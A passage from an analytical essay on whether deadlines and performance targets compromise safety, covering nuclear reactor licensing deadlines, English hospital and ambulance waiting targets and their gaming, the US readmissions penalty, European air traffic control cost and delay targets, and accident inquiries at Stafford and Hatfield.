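Supporters of deadlines have a serious case. Applicants pay the NRC by the hour, so a long review costs them more and gives the agency little reason to hurry. The order notes that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. It argues that the NRC has tried to protect people from very remote risks without regard to the consequences. One consequence is that coal and gas plants keep running in place of reactors that were never built, and their pollution kills people every year. A fixed date also helps a company raise money for a project. The NRC can meet a deadline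 by refusing an application, so the deadline does not force it to approve one.

The drug evidence bears mainly on that last argument, because the FDA was equally free to refuse and still bunched its approvals before the deadline. In some respects the reactor deadlines are stricter than the FDA's were:

| | Drug reviews under the 1992 law | Reactor licences under the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for late decisions | One in ten | None, unless the applicant is at fault |
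| How money enforces the deadline | Congress weighs the record when it renews the fees | A fixed cap on the hourly fees the NRC can recover |
| Staff | Fees pay for more reviewers | Job cuts overall, though licensing teams may grow |

Suppose a reviewer finds an unexpected weakness in a cooling system in the seventeenth month. Refusing the licence would be drastic if the fault can probably be fixed, and missing the deadline would add hours of work that the NRC may be unable to charge for. It would be easiest to approve the design with conditions. That may be safe, but only if the conditions are good and inspectors later check that they are met.

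The order also requires the NRC to reconsider how it sets radiation limits, including its assumption that even the smallest dose carries some risk. If reactors licensed after the order prove more or less safe than earlier ones, it will be hard to tell whether the deadlines or the new limits were responsible.

Accident figures cannot settle the matter soon, because new reactors take years to build and, by the 3/*n* rule, ten of them would have to run for 3,000 years without a serious accident to exclude a rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years. The reviews will provide evidence much earlier. Within a few years, researchers should be able to see whether the NRC's approvals bunch in the last weeks before the deadline, whether licences carry more unresolved conditions than they used to, and how often the NRC has to amend a licence soon after granting it.

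## Hospital targets for waiting times and readmissions

Researchers can judge the effects of hospital targets sooner than those of reactor deadlines, because many patients die soon after treatment. About 2% of people who visit a major English emergency department die within 30 days. With millions of records, researchers can detect even a small change in that figure. The best-studied targets are the waiting-time ones that England backed with star ratings, and an American penalty on hospitals whose patients are readmitted too soon.

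### Star ratings in England

The yearly ratings ran from zero to three stars. A few key targets, mostly for waiting times, decided which trusts (the bodies that run English hospitals and ambulance services) had failed. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) describe the consequences of failure. In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 zero-star hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In 2004 the *Sun* newspaper named the heads of nine zero-star hospitals under the headline "You make us sick!". Nurses at one hospital asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street.

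The scoring had sharp thresholds. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. In 2004–05, a service that reached 65% to 74% of these calls in time received two penalty points, but one that reached less than 65% received six, which was enough to lose all its stars.

Reported waits fell quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an English emergency department. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3% did, although more people were using the departments. Bevan and Hood also report that in March 2003 almost no patients on England's waiting lists for planned hospital admission had waited over 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

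All four countries adopted the eight-minute ambulance target, but only England attached it to star ratings. England met the target on average from 2003, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time. When the Welsh service missed its target, the government lowered the required share of calls to 65% and then to 60%, but the service missed both lower targets.

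England's ambulance services also had to answer less urgent calls, which counted for less in the ratings or not at all:

| Standard | Weight in the star ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 of 32 | 25 of 31 |
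| 95% of other calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Minor target until 2004, then none | 13 of 32 | 7 of 31 (first half of year) |
| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |

Response times improved most where missing a target could lower a service's star rating. Elsewhere they did not worsen sharply, although the share of less urgent calls that the worst service reached within eight minutes fell from 35% to 27%. When officials dropped the minor target in 2004, the number of services meeting that standard fell from 11 to 7. These results suggest that services met the key target largely by adding capacity or using it better, though service for other callers got somewhat worse. Essex, for example, bought new vehicles and improved its staffing.

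The comparison between countries is observational, and England's health service also received large increases in funding. However, Bevan and Hamblin cite research that differences in total funding did not explain the gap between the countries. The Welsh ambulance service spent more per head than rural English services and performed worse. The comparison cannot separate the effect of public shame from that of the threat of dismissal, because English managers faced both.

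### How much of the improvement was real

Inspectors found that about a third of English ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. When times are recorded accurately, the number of calls declines fairly smoothly as response time increases. Some services reported a spike at exactly eight minutes and too few calls just after it. The inspectors fitted a line to the number of calls with response times between seven and eight minutes, used it to predict the number between eight and nine minutes, and compared that prediction with the number reported.

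Bevan and Hamblin estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's result by at most 6%, while reported performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. They concluded that most of the gain was real. They were more troubled that each service applied the definition of a life-threatening call for itself. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. A service that classed few calls this way could concentrate on them, but a patient in real danger might not be included.

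The manipulation continued after inspectors exposed it. A 2006 audit found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. In Wiltshire, which inspectors had already identified as one of the worst offenders, control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

Hospital figures had similar problems. For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had left the department within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said the same. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring their performance. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. A 2001 audit found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, three of them for about three years or more, so some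 of this gaming began before the first star ratings.

False figures alone do not show that patients were harmed. In the clearest case of harm that Bevan and Hood report, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients' first appointments without falsifying any figures. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

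The star ratings would not have revealed this. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. Even a three-star hospital could therefore contain a dangerous department.

### The four-hour target and deaths

The best evidence that a speed target can save lives comes from the emergency department target. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 English departments between April 2011 and March 2013. A patient's measured wait ended on admission, discharge or transfer. A hospital that missed the 95% target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency visit.

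The researchers could not compare waits with and without the target, because no national data existed from before it and it applied to every English hospital. They used a *bunching* method instead. A graph of departures against time has a large spike just before four hours. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the parts of the graph well away from the spike, before 180 minutes and after 400, and used it to estimate when patients would have left without the target. By this estimate, patients in the affected range left 21 minutes earlier on average, and those who left within four hours only because of the target left 59 minutes earlier.

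Comparing deaths is harder, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. If the target makes some of them leave before four hours, the death rate among patients leaving before then rises even if nobody's treatment changes. The researchers therefore calculated what that death rate would have been with the new mix of patients but no change in their outcomes. As an invented example, suppose that without the target 2% of patients who leave in the fourth hour die, and 4% of those who leave later. If the target moves enough of the later patients into the fourth hour to make up a quarter of those leaving then, the expected death rate for that hour is 2.5%. An actual rate of 2.2% would mean that the target had saved three in every thousand of these patients.

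Gruber and colleagues estimated that the share of patients who died within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. After a year, the reduction was still about 3%. They kept the 14% figure when they published the study in a journal in 2023. They calculate that, because of the target, about 17,800 more patients in 2012–13 lived for at least 30 days after their visit.

The target also distorted medical decisions. The chance of admission rose by 4.6 percentage points, or about an eighth, but patients did not receive significantly more hospital treatment overall. Hospitals apparently admitted many of the extra patients to meet the time limit. Spending rose by about $129 per patient, nearly all of it for these admissions. If each patient saved lived one extra year, a year of life cost about $43,000, slightly above the $28,000 to $42,000 that Britain's health service usually considers good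 value. The true cost may be lower, since the government paid hospitals a standard fee even for admissions that used few resources.

### Why faster treatment helped

Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved these patients. Gruber and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing groups of patients. The target reduced waits and deaths more for patients with more serious diagnoses, but it did not increase admissions more for them. When the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but about the same reduction in deaths. Both patterns suggest that the shorter waits saved the patients. In a column for VoxEU, the researchers cautioned that these comparisons do not prove the cause.

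The causes of death fit the same explanation. The death rate fell most among patients with blood poisoning, strokes and other damage to blood vessels, for whom prompt treatment matters a great deal. Deaths from cancer, which an hour in an emergency department is unlikely to affect, did not fall significantly.

A uniform deadline helped because doctors try to treat urgent cases first but cannot always recognise them on arrival. A stroke, for example, can look like a headache. A rule that speeds up care for everyone hurries many patients who could safely have waited, but it also speeds up care for those whose danger nobody has noticed yet. In the terms of the economic models, speed and safety were complements for these patients, and without a deadline departments had chosen too little speed.

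The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The method assumes that patients whom staff hurried out before four hours were similar to those who still stayed longer. The two groups matched on age and arrival by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, but that would make the target look less beneficial than it was. The method also assumes that the target did not affect patients who would have left within three hours. In support, the researchers found that these patients did not wait noticeably longer when others in the department were approaching the limit.

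HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports on a separate study of more than five million patients in England from 2016 to 2018. The study found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. If that harm built up steadily from the four-hour mark, each hour would add about 0.4 percentage points to the death rate, and 21 minutes would add about 0.14. Gruber and colleagues' estimate is nearly three times as large. The comparison is rough, because the patients were different and the harm may not build up steadily, but 14% could well be too high.

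The study also measured only the effect of the four-hour limit in departments as they were from 2011 to 2013. It left out the effects of the staff and computer systems that hospitals had added to meet the target when it was new. Those additions may have saved more lives or used money that other patients needed.

### Ambulance queues and beds in corridors

The four-hour clock started when a patient entered the department. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. An ambulance in a queue cannot answer another call, and Bevan and Hood cite a report of a death linked to such a delay. The person most at risk was somebody still at home, whom neither the hospital's waiting times nor the mortality estimate by Gruber and colleagues would include. The ambulance service had to meet its own target with fewer vehicles, although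 it did not control the queue.

Another result was care in corridors. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed for emergency patients within 12 hours of admitting them. Inspectors reported in 2002 that hospitals sometimes met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds, which left patients in the corridor. Patients there have little privacy, and staff may find it harder to watch them or to reach them with equipment in an emergency.

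Counting deaths can reveal harm of this kind even when it does not appear in the waiting figures. If a patient left the emergency department on time and died in a corridor the next day, the waiting figures would record a success, but a count of deaths within 30 days would include the patient. Gruber and colleagues' estimate therefore accounts for fatal harm to emergency patients after they left the department. It does not cover pain, indignity or injuries that patients survived.

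As a similar check on ambulances, Bevan and Hamblin suggested measuring how often crews restarted a patient's heart as well as how quickly they arrived. The eight-minute target rested on evidence that a quick response saves people whose hearts have stopped. In Scottish data, only 6% of those whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that reaching them within five to eight minutes would raise this to between 8% and 10%. If response times improved but crews did not restart hearts more often, officials would have reason to doubt the reported times.

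### The American penalty for readmissions

Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pays less to hospitals where too many patients are readmitted within 30 days of going home. Readmission is a form of care, although it may also be a sign of poor care. The programme at first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. According to *Reducing Heart Failure Hospital Readmissions*, officials compared each hospital with the national average for similar hospitals, and the largest penalty in the first year was 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments. A researcher quoted by AJMC put the total penalties since 2012 at nearly $2 billion.

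The programme did not penalise deaths. A patient's death at home ten days after discharge does not raise the hospital's readmission rate, so doctors might hesitate to readmit a patient who needs a hospital bed. *Epidemiology of geographic disparities in heart failure among US older adults* lists other suspected tactics, such as delaying readmission until after day 30 or keeping patients under "observation" without formally admitting them.

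Readmissions fell after Congress created the programme in 2010. The readmission rate for heart failure fell from 23.0% in 2006 to 21.4% in 2014. But over the same years, the share of heart-failure patients who died within 30 days of leaving hospital rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. Researchers disagree about whether the programme caused any of that rise.

Several studies suggest that deaths rose after readmission penalties were announced or took effect. Wadhera and colleagues examined more than eight million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they found that deaths in the month after discharge rose by 0.22% after the announcement for patients with heart failure or pneumonia. Gupta and colleagues found a rise in deaths at hospitals in a voluntary heart-failure registry. The review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* describes another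 study, of about 124,000 Medicare records, in which heart-failure deaths were significantly higher after the penalties began.

In *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion using Medicare records for 2006 to 2014, which included four million stays for heart failure. Deaths after discharge were already rising, and the trend did not change significantly in April 2010, just after the programme was announced, or in October 2012, when the penalties began. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, an official body, also found no link between the programme and deaths. In *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, Huckfeldt, Escarce and colleagues (2019) found that deaths rose among white patients with heart failure, but that death trends for pneumonia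 were stable.

Much of the dispute comes down to three choices that the researchers made:

- **Which hospitals to study.** Khera and colleagues argue that hospitals in a voluntary registry may not be typical of the country. This is a fair objection to the study by Gupta and colleagues, but not to that of Wadhera and colleagues, who also used national Medicare data.
- **Which deaths to count.** Fewer heart-failure patients were dying inside hospital, and some of those who survived to go home probably died soon afterwards. Once Khera and colleagues counted deaths in hospital and after discharge together, and adjusted for how ill patients were, the death rate fell.
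- **What would have happened anyway.** Hospitals were admitting fewer heart-failure patients, and those they did admit were sicker. A researcher who adjusts too little for this will blame the programme for deaths that had other causes.

The strongest argument that the programme did not cause the rise in heart-failure deaths after discharge is timing. Khera and colleagues found that the rise began in 2007, three years before the programme was announced. Hospitals might have changed their behaviour early, because policymakers were discussing the idea from 2007. But readmissions did not start falling until 2010, so it is hard to see how avoiding them could have harmed patients before then.

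The two main results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. In Khera and colleagues' data, the monthly rise in heart-failure deaths after discharge went from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points when the programme was announced. Over the 30 months before the penalties began, the extra 0.006 points a month would add up to about 0.18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.45. This increase is not statistically significant, but the data do not exclude harm as large as Wadhera and colleagues reported. The programme may have caused a small rise in heart-failure deaths or none. It probably did not cause most of the increase, because deaths were already rising before the announcement.

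### When speed and safety conflict

The emergency department and the eye clinic were in the same health service, and both had to hurry. One of the main differences was which patients the target covered. The four-hour limit applied to nearly everyone in the emergency department, so staff could gain little by neglecting one patient to hurry another. The eye clinic's target applied only to new patients, so the clinic could meet it by taking appointments from existing ones. Ambulance queues also harmed people outside the hospital's target. An official designing a waiting target can therefore identify in advance the patients who share the same staff, rooms or vehicles but are not covered by it, and monitor what happens to them.

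The safety of a deadline also depends on which part of the process it shortens. Nearly half of the time that the four-hour target saved came from the wait before treatment began, so cutting it took nothing away from the patient's care. Most of the rest came from shorter treatment in the department, but patients received as many treatments there as before and slightly more tests, and those admitted reached a specialist sooner. A deadline for reviewing a drug or a reactor can be just as harmless if it removes weeks in which the application sits unread. It is more dangerous if it cuts the time reviewers spend examining the evidence, and reviewers can meet a target for total review time either way.

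## European air traffic control, where cost and delay had targets before safety did

In air traffic control, a delay is often a safety measure. When more flights are due in a block of airspace than its controllers can handle, flow managers keep some aircraft on the ground until there is room. A target for less delay therefore puts pressure on flow managers to hold fewer aircraft, even though holding them helps to keep aircraft apart. A target for lower cost can create the same pressure, because a centre with fewer controllers can safely handle fewer flights at once. The European Union set targets for both delay and cost for 2012 to 2014, but set none for safety until 2015.

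### Who sets the targets and who pays

Most European countries have one air traffic control provider, usually state-owned, that airlines have to use when they cross the country. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Single European Sky* (2017), airlines pay up to €9 billion a year for air traffic services, or about €900 a flight.

The European Commission sets the Union-wide targets, with advice from a panel called the Performance Review Body. A committee of member states can block or postpone its decision. Each country's supervisory authority then draws up a plan with local targets, which bind the country and its provider. The Commission checks the plans against the Union-wide targets and can demand corrections. Norway and Switzerland also take part. The European Court of Auditors found that agreeing the targets for 2015 to 2019 had taken almost four years and was still not complete.

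The cost target works through prices. Each plan fixes the provider's costs in advance and divides them by the expected traffic, measured in service units that combine distance flown with aircraft weight. For 2014, the European Commission assumed costs of €6,179 million and traffic of 114.61 million units, which gives the target of €53.92 per unit, apart from rounding.

Before 2012, providers passed all their costs on to airlines, so they gained nothing by saving money. Under the scheme, a provider keeps what it saves against its plan for most costs, and bears any overspend. If it planned to spend €500 million, it keeps €10 million by spending only €490 million and loses €10 million by spending €510 million. Some costs outside the provider's control are exempt, and airlines share the risk that traffic differs from the forecast.

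The incentive to avoid delays was much weaker. Financial rewards and penalties for delay were optional in the first period, and only one country introduced any optional incentives. Delay incentives became compulsory in 2015, but the Performance Review Body's *PRB Monitoring Report 2018* put providers' penalties for 2018 at €4 million, when delays cost airlines €1.7 billion. Safety had no financial incentives, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 390/2013* (2013) excluded it on account of its "overriding nature".

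### Three targets, and none for safety

The table compares the targets with results from the European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of the Single European Sky Performance and Charging Schemes* (2018). Costs are in 2009 prices.

| Measure | Starting point | Target for 2014 | Result in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per service unit | €59.97 (2011) | €53.92 | €54.15 |
| Average delay per flight from air traffic restrictions en route | 0.93 minutes (2009) | 0.5 minutes | 0.61 minutes |
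| Extra length of planned routes over the shortest path | 5.42% (2009) | 4.67% | 4.90% |
| Safety | Not applicable | None | Not applicable |

The route target was to cut the extra distance by 0.75 percentage points, or about a seventh, though it is often described as a 0.75% reduction.

The Commission gave two reasons for the missing safety target in a set of questions and answers, which EUbusiness republished as *Single European Sky Performance Scheme* (2012). First, the scheme aimed to keep safety at least at the level already required by separate rules from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Second, safety indicators for use from 2015 were still being developed.

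The Commission did monitor safety in the meantime. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1216/2011* (2011) defined three indicators:

- **Effectiveness of safety management.** Providers and supervisory authorities answered a questionnaire about their safety policy, risk management, assurance, promotion and culture.
- **Severity classification.** They reported whether they had used a common method to grade incidents. These included losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, and runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway.
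- **Just culture.** Another questionnaire asked how far staff could report honest mistakes without punishment.

None of these indicators measured how many incidents happened. *Performance scheme* (Pejović, 2014), a presentation on behalf of the Performance Review Body, reports that some national plans did include safety targets.

### The safety targets that followed

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 11 March 2014 setting the Union-wide performance targets* (2014) turned two of the three indicators into targets for 2015 to 2019. By the end of 2019, providers had to reach level D in four areas of safety management and the lower level C in safety culture. Supervisory authorities had to reach level C in all five areas. Providers also had to grade the severity of at least 80% of the relevant incidents by 2017 and all of them by 2019.

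The Union-wide safety target for 2025 to 2029 is still a minimum level of safety management. This level is a *maturity score*, which measures how well an organisation has set up its procedures, but not how likely an accident is. For example, a provider could raise its score by adopting a thorough procedure for assessing the risks of a new shift pattern and training its managers to use it. The score would not show whether one group of controllers was regularly handling too many aircraft at night.

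A score based on a questionnaire also depends on honest answers. Pejović reported that EASA had checked some countries' scores for 2012 and found about three-quarters of them generally correct. Among the countries it had not inspected, a third gave inconsistent answers or too little justification. The scores did not yet have Union-wide targets, so a desire to meet a target can't explain most of the errors. A target gives organisations another reason to score themselves generously, although the temptation should be limited because there is no financial reward.

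The severity target has a different weakness. A provider meets it by grading the incidents that staff report, however many there are, so it could meet the target while losses of separation became more common. One advantage of this design is that the provider gains nothing by discouraging staff from reporting minor incidents.

From 2015, countries also had to report the number of losses of separation and runway incursions, but had no targets for them. The European Commission later advised against targets for such outcomes, arguing in its evaluation that they would undermine just culture and might make flying less safe. The concern is reasonable because incident counts depend heavily on staff reports.

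### What happened to costs, delays and staff

Costs fell less than planned, even though the scheme's rules appear to give providers a strong incentive to cut them. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the average price per unit fell by only 4% between 2011 and 2016, although the Commission had aimed for reductions of more than 3% a year. This was mainly because traffic fell short of the forecasts, so providers had fewer flights to spread their fixed costs across. Most of the longer-term fall in prices came between 2004 and 2008, before the scheme existed.

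Even the modest improvement may not have come from the targets. The European Commission concluded that the scheme had not accelerated cost savings and that growing traffic explained most of the later fall in unit costs. However, the chairman of Eurocontrol's review commission wrote in *PRR 2017* that binding targets had contributed to a steady improvement in cost-efficiency. (Eurocontrol is the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic.) If the European Commission is right, the targets hardly changed what providers spent, so the early years are a poor test of whether cost targets harm safety.

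Delays fell sharply at first, from an average of about 1.4 minutes per flight in 2008–11 to about 0.6 minutes in 2012–15. But strikes and a shortage of controllers had made 2010 and 2011 unusually bad, and lower traffic than expected helped in the following years. A fairer comparison is with 2005 and 2006, when traffic was similar to 2012–14 and delays were 0.9 to 1 minute per flight. Measured against those years, delays still fell by about a third or more. They began to rise after 2013, and by 2016 they were about twice the target.

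Staffing connects the cost and delay targets. In 2018, salaries and pensions made up around 60% of a provider's costs, so a provider that needs large savings will probably have to consider cutting staff costs. The European Commission attributed about 80% of delay in 2008–11 to limits on control capacity and staffing, and about 60% in 2012–15. Applied to the average delays, these shares imply that delay from these causes fell from about 1.1 minutes per flight to 0.4. That doesn't suggest a general shortage of controllers in the scheme's first years, although lower traffic would have hidden one. But capacity and staffing problems were the main reason delays rose in 2015 and 2016.

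A centre that is short of controllers can delay flights or give each controller more aircraft to handle. Only the second reduces the margin of safety. Because the penalties for delay were so small, providers could delay flights at little cost. The rise in delays may therefore mean that controllers kept to their safety limits and understaffing made passengers late instead. If so, a much larger penalty for delay could have made the scheme more dangerous, unless it also led providers to hire enough controllers.

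Comparisons with the United States suggest that Europe could save money without overloading controllers. In 2014, the countries in Eurocontrol had 63 en-route control centres and 17,500 controllers, while the United States handled about 50% more flight hours with 23 centres and 12,960 controllers. The European Court of Auditors argued that merging centres would lower costs, especially if one could cover for another in quiet periods. But none of the regional groupings the EU had created for such cooperation had merged centres. National governments worried about sovereignty, revenue and jobs.

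Providers saved money by postponing investment. In 2012–14 they invested about 25% less than planned, a shortfall of roughly €750 million, and in 2015 they invested 27% less. Airlines still paid for some of the missing equipment because prices included an allowance for its financing and depreciation. The rules did not require providers to return this money, so a provider could profit by delaying modernisation.

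The Commission was concerned that postponed investment would limit future capacity. Postponement could also affect safety if old equipment fails more often or gives controllers fewer warnings of conflicts, but that effect would take years to appear. Replacing equipment can also cause delays, as the introduction of a new operating system did at some centres in France.

### Lost separation and runway incursions

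The European Commission found in its evaluation that safety management scores improved steadily from 2012 to 2015, apart from a sharp deterioration at one provider. Serious incidents that air traffic services had contributed to also became less common in 2012–14. These trends are some evidence against a large and immediate loss of safety.

The incident counts are harder to interpret, because the total rose while the number of dangerous incidents fell. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, countries in Eurocontrol reported 2,097 losses of separation in 2013, and preliminary figures for 2014 showed 2,274, a rise of 8%. The number classed as risk-bearing, meaning serious or major, fell by 30%, from 30 to 21.

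The fall from 30 to 21 could easily be chance, since a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in four if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The rise in the total is too large to be chance alone, but it could mean either that controllers lost separation more often or that more of them reported it. More reporting of minor incidents would fit both changes.

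Reported runway incursions rose by 15% in 2013. They are an even less direct measure of the scheme's effects, because a pilot who misunderstands an instruction or a driver who takes a wrong turn can cause one. Changes in reporting may again account for some of the increase.

Reporting changed over these years. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014* begins its air traffic figures in 2010 because reporting had increased significantly from 2008. In a separate database covering all of aviation, countries entered nearly 500 reports a day in 2013 but 398 a day in 2014. The consultancy Aerossurance's *EASA Annual Safety Review 2014 Published* found no apparent reason for the fall.

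The grading of incidents was also changing. In Pejović's figures, organisations had used the common method for 36% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of incident and who did the grading. If providers grade more incidents, or grade them differently, the number classed as serious can change even if flying is as safe as before.

EASA partly deals with these problems by calculating two rates, one for all reported incidents and one for risk-bearing incidents only. Staff are less likely to leave a near-collision unreported than a minor infringement, so the second rate should depend less on their willingness to report. Automatic systems that detect losses of separation from radar data would help more. The 2013 regulation required providers to report whether they used such systems, but set no target for their use. A provider's incident count may well rise after it installs one, so the figures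 from before and after would not be comparable.

Accidents are far too rare to show whether the cost and delay targets affected safety. Europe had a record 10.6 million flights in 2017 and one reported accident to which air traffic management directly contributed, according to ADS's *EUROCONTROL's PRC publishes PRR for 2017* (2018). One accident in a year is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from almost none to five or six a year.

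### Why the trend cannot settle the cause

The scheme began in every participating country at the same time, so there was no similar group outside it to use for comparison. Hausman's study of reactor sales had such a group. The European Commission compared results with those of earlier years and acknowledged that it could not separate the scheme's effects from those of other changes.

Several of those changes could have improved safety on their own. The reforms of 2009 extended EASA's responsibilities to air traffic management, and in 2011 the Commission appointed a network manager to coordinate traffic across Europe. Traffic was also lower than expected. When traffic in a block of airspace rises by 10%, the number of pairs of aircraft that could come into conflict rises by about 21%, so lighter traffic can make controllers' work considerably safer. The figures would have improved even if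 cost targets did some harm, as long as these other changes did more good.

The small number of dangerous incidents also limits what a comparison over time could detect. Suppose there were 30 risk-bearing losses of separation a year before the scheme. With three years of data from before the scheme and three from after, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the yearly number increased to about 44. They would probably miss an increase of a fifth, to 36 a year, which would still be serious.

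Comparing countries offers a better test. The Commission said in 2012 that Spain and Portugal had made major efforts to meet the cost target, while countries including Britain, France and Germany had made relatively minor ones. If cost pressure harmed safety, incident rates should have worsened more in Spain and Portugal. But the continent has only 20 or 30 risk-bearing incidents a year, so each country has very few. A 2010 Spanish law had also changed controllers' working conditions, which greatly reduced staff costs before the scheme began.

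### Whether the safety targets were a real check

A few of the organisations that the European Commission consulted wanted to remove safety from the scheme, because safety is a condition of flying and EASA already monitors it. The Commission, whose evaluation drew on advice from the Performance Review Body, argued that safety should stay as a "counterbalance" to the other targets.

The same evaluation gives good reason to doubt that the counterbalance worked. Providers complained that targets for cost and service quality conflicted with each other, but reported no conflict between those targets and safety. The Commission attributed this to the safety indicators, which concern how providers manage safety rather than their actual safety performance. A provider could improve its written procedures while cutting costs elsewhere, so meeting the safety target rarely required it to give up savings.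 The target might still help if better procedures led managers to reject a dangerous cut, but a maturity score cannot show whether they did.

The European Transport Workers' Federation, which represents air traffic unions, claims that cost dominates the scheme. Staff associations told the Commission that airlines had too much say in setting targets, and that this made the cost targets unrealistic and operations more rigid. These groups have an interest in resisting cost cuts, which can mean fewer jobs or lower pay. Airlines have the opposite interest and wanted more pressure on costs.

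The unions are right that cost targets carried by far the strongest financial incentive. The results support their claim less well, because costs fell slowly and the available safety measures mostly improved. The European Court of Auditors, unlike the unions, has no stake in the dispute, but its work does not resolve it because it compared results with targets for cost, delay and route length, but not for safety.

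Much therefore depended on the national supervisory authorities, which had to oversee providers' safety and draw up the performance plans. From the second period, each plan had to assess its own effect on safety and include any measures needed to protect it. This could have been a stronger check than a maturity score, because the authorities had to consider in advance how a particular saving would affect safety. But they told the Commission that nobody had developed a method for assessing how the targets affected one another.

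Many of the supervisors also lacked money and expertise. The European Commission found that some relied on the providers' own experts, which put the supervisors' independence at risk. In France, according to the European Court of Auditors, the supervisor and the provider reported to the same director general and shared a budget that came mainly from air traffic charges. In Hungary, the supervisor lacked the resources to do its job. Where a country recovered its supervisor's costs through those charges, the cost target covered the supervisor's spending too. The Commission had proposed in 2013 to make the supervisors more independent "as a matter of priority", but the auditors found in 2017 that nothing had changed.

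## What accident inquiries found about targets

Incident counts could not show whether Europe's cost and delay targets had led any manager to accept more risk, but accident investigators can examine such decisions directly. Four well-documented cases concern an English hospital, the British railway, an American oil refinery and an airliner.

### Neglect at Stafford hospital

The Mid Staffordshire trust ran the hospital in Stafford. In 2005 its board decided to seek foundation status, which would give the trust more independence from the government. *NHS standards* (Bidgood, 2013) explains that applicants had to show strong finances and meet targets on measures such as waiting times. No target covered whether nurses fed patients, washed them or helped them to the toilet.

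The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries into the hospital. At the first, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Inquiry of 2010, patients and relatives described how staff had left people in soiled sheets, put water out of their reach and ignored requests for help. One woman often had to wash faeces off the hands of her mother, who caught two serious infections there.

The financial target did harm mainly through staff cuts. The trust set out to save about £10 million in 2006–07, roughly 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts, including nurses. The board did not properly assess how the cuts would affect care, although some wards were already short of nurses.

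The four-hour limit for emergency patients also did harm. A nurse told Francis that staff regularly falsified waiting times to avoid recording a missed target. The Healthcare Commission, which inspected hospitals at the time, reported in 2009 that doctors had left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor problems who were close to the limit. A sprained wrist counted as much towards the target as internal bleeding and took far less time to treat. Even a target that covers nearly everyone in a department can worsen care for the sickest patients if there are too few doctors.

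Francis reported again in 2013, after the longer Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry. According to HFMA's *The Francis report*, he mainly blamed the board in his covering letter, because it had failed to listen to patients, correct deficiencies or tackle a culture that tolerated poor standards. He attributed that failure only partly to the focus on access targets, finances and foundation trust status. Senior doctors had also withdrawn from running the hospital, and the first inquiry had found that staff were poorly trained.

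Outside scrutiny did not make up for what the targets left out. Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* notes that the regional health authority and the Department of Health examined the trust before it applied for foundation status, and that local scrutiny committees detected no systemic failings. The trust won foundation status in February 2008. Its failings came to light partly through its death rates, but mainly because a group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

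This is a difficult case for the argument that separate rules can protect the safety that targets do not measure, because the hospital had standards and inspectors throughout. The body that granted foundation status concentrated on finance and management and relied on other agencies to judge care, but those agencies had not found the problem either.

### A cracked rail at Hatfield

On 17 October 2000, an express train derailed at 115 mph near Hatfield, north of London. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. A cracked rail had broken up under the train, one section of it into more than 300 pieces.

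Railtrack, the private company that owned the rail network, paid contractors to maintain it, including Balfour Beatty at Hatfield. Railtrack had to pay compensation for delays, and the rail regulator was pressing it to keep trains running. A writer in the trade magazine Passenger Transport, who had worked for a train operator, says that Railtrack avoided speed restrictions to reduce the compensation it paid, and that maintenance suffered.

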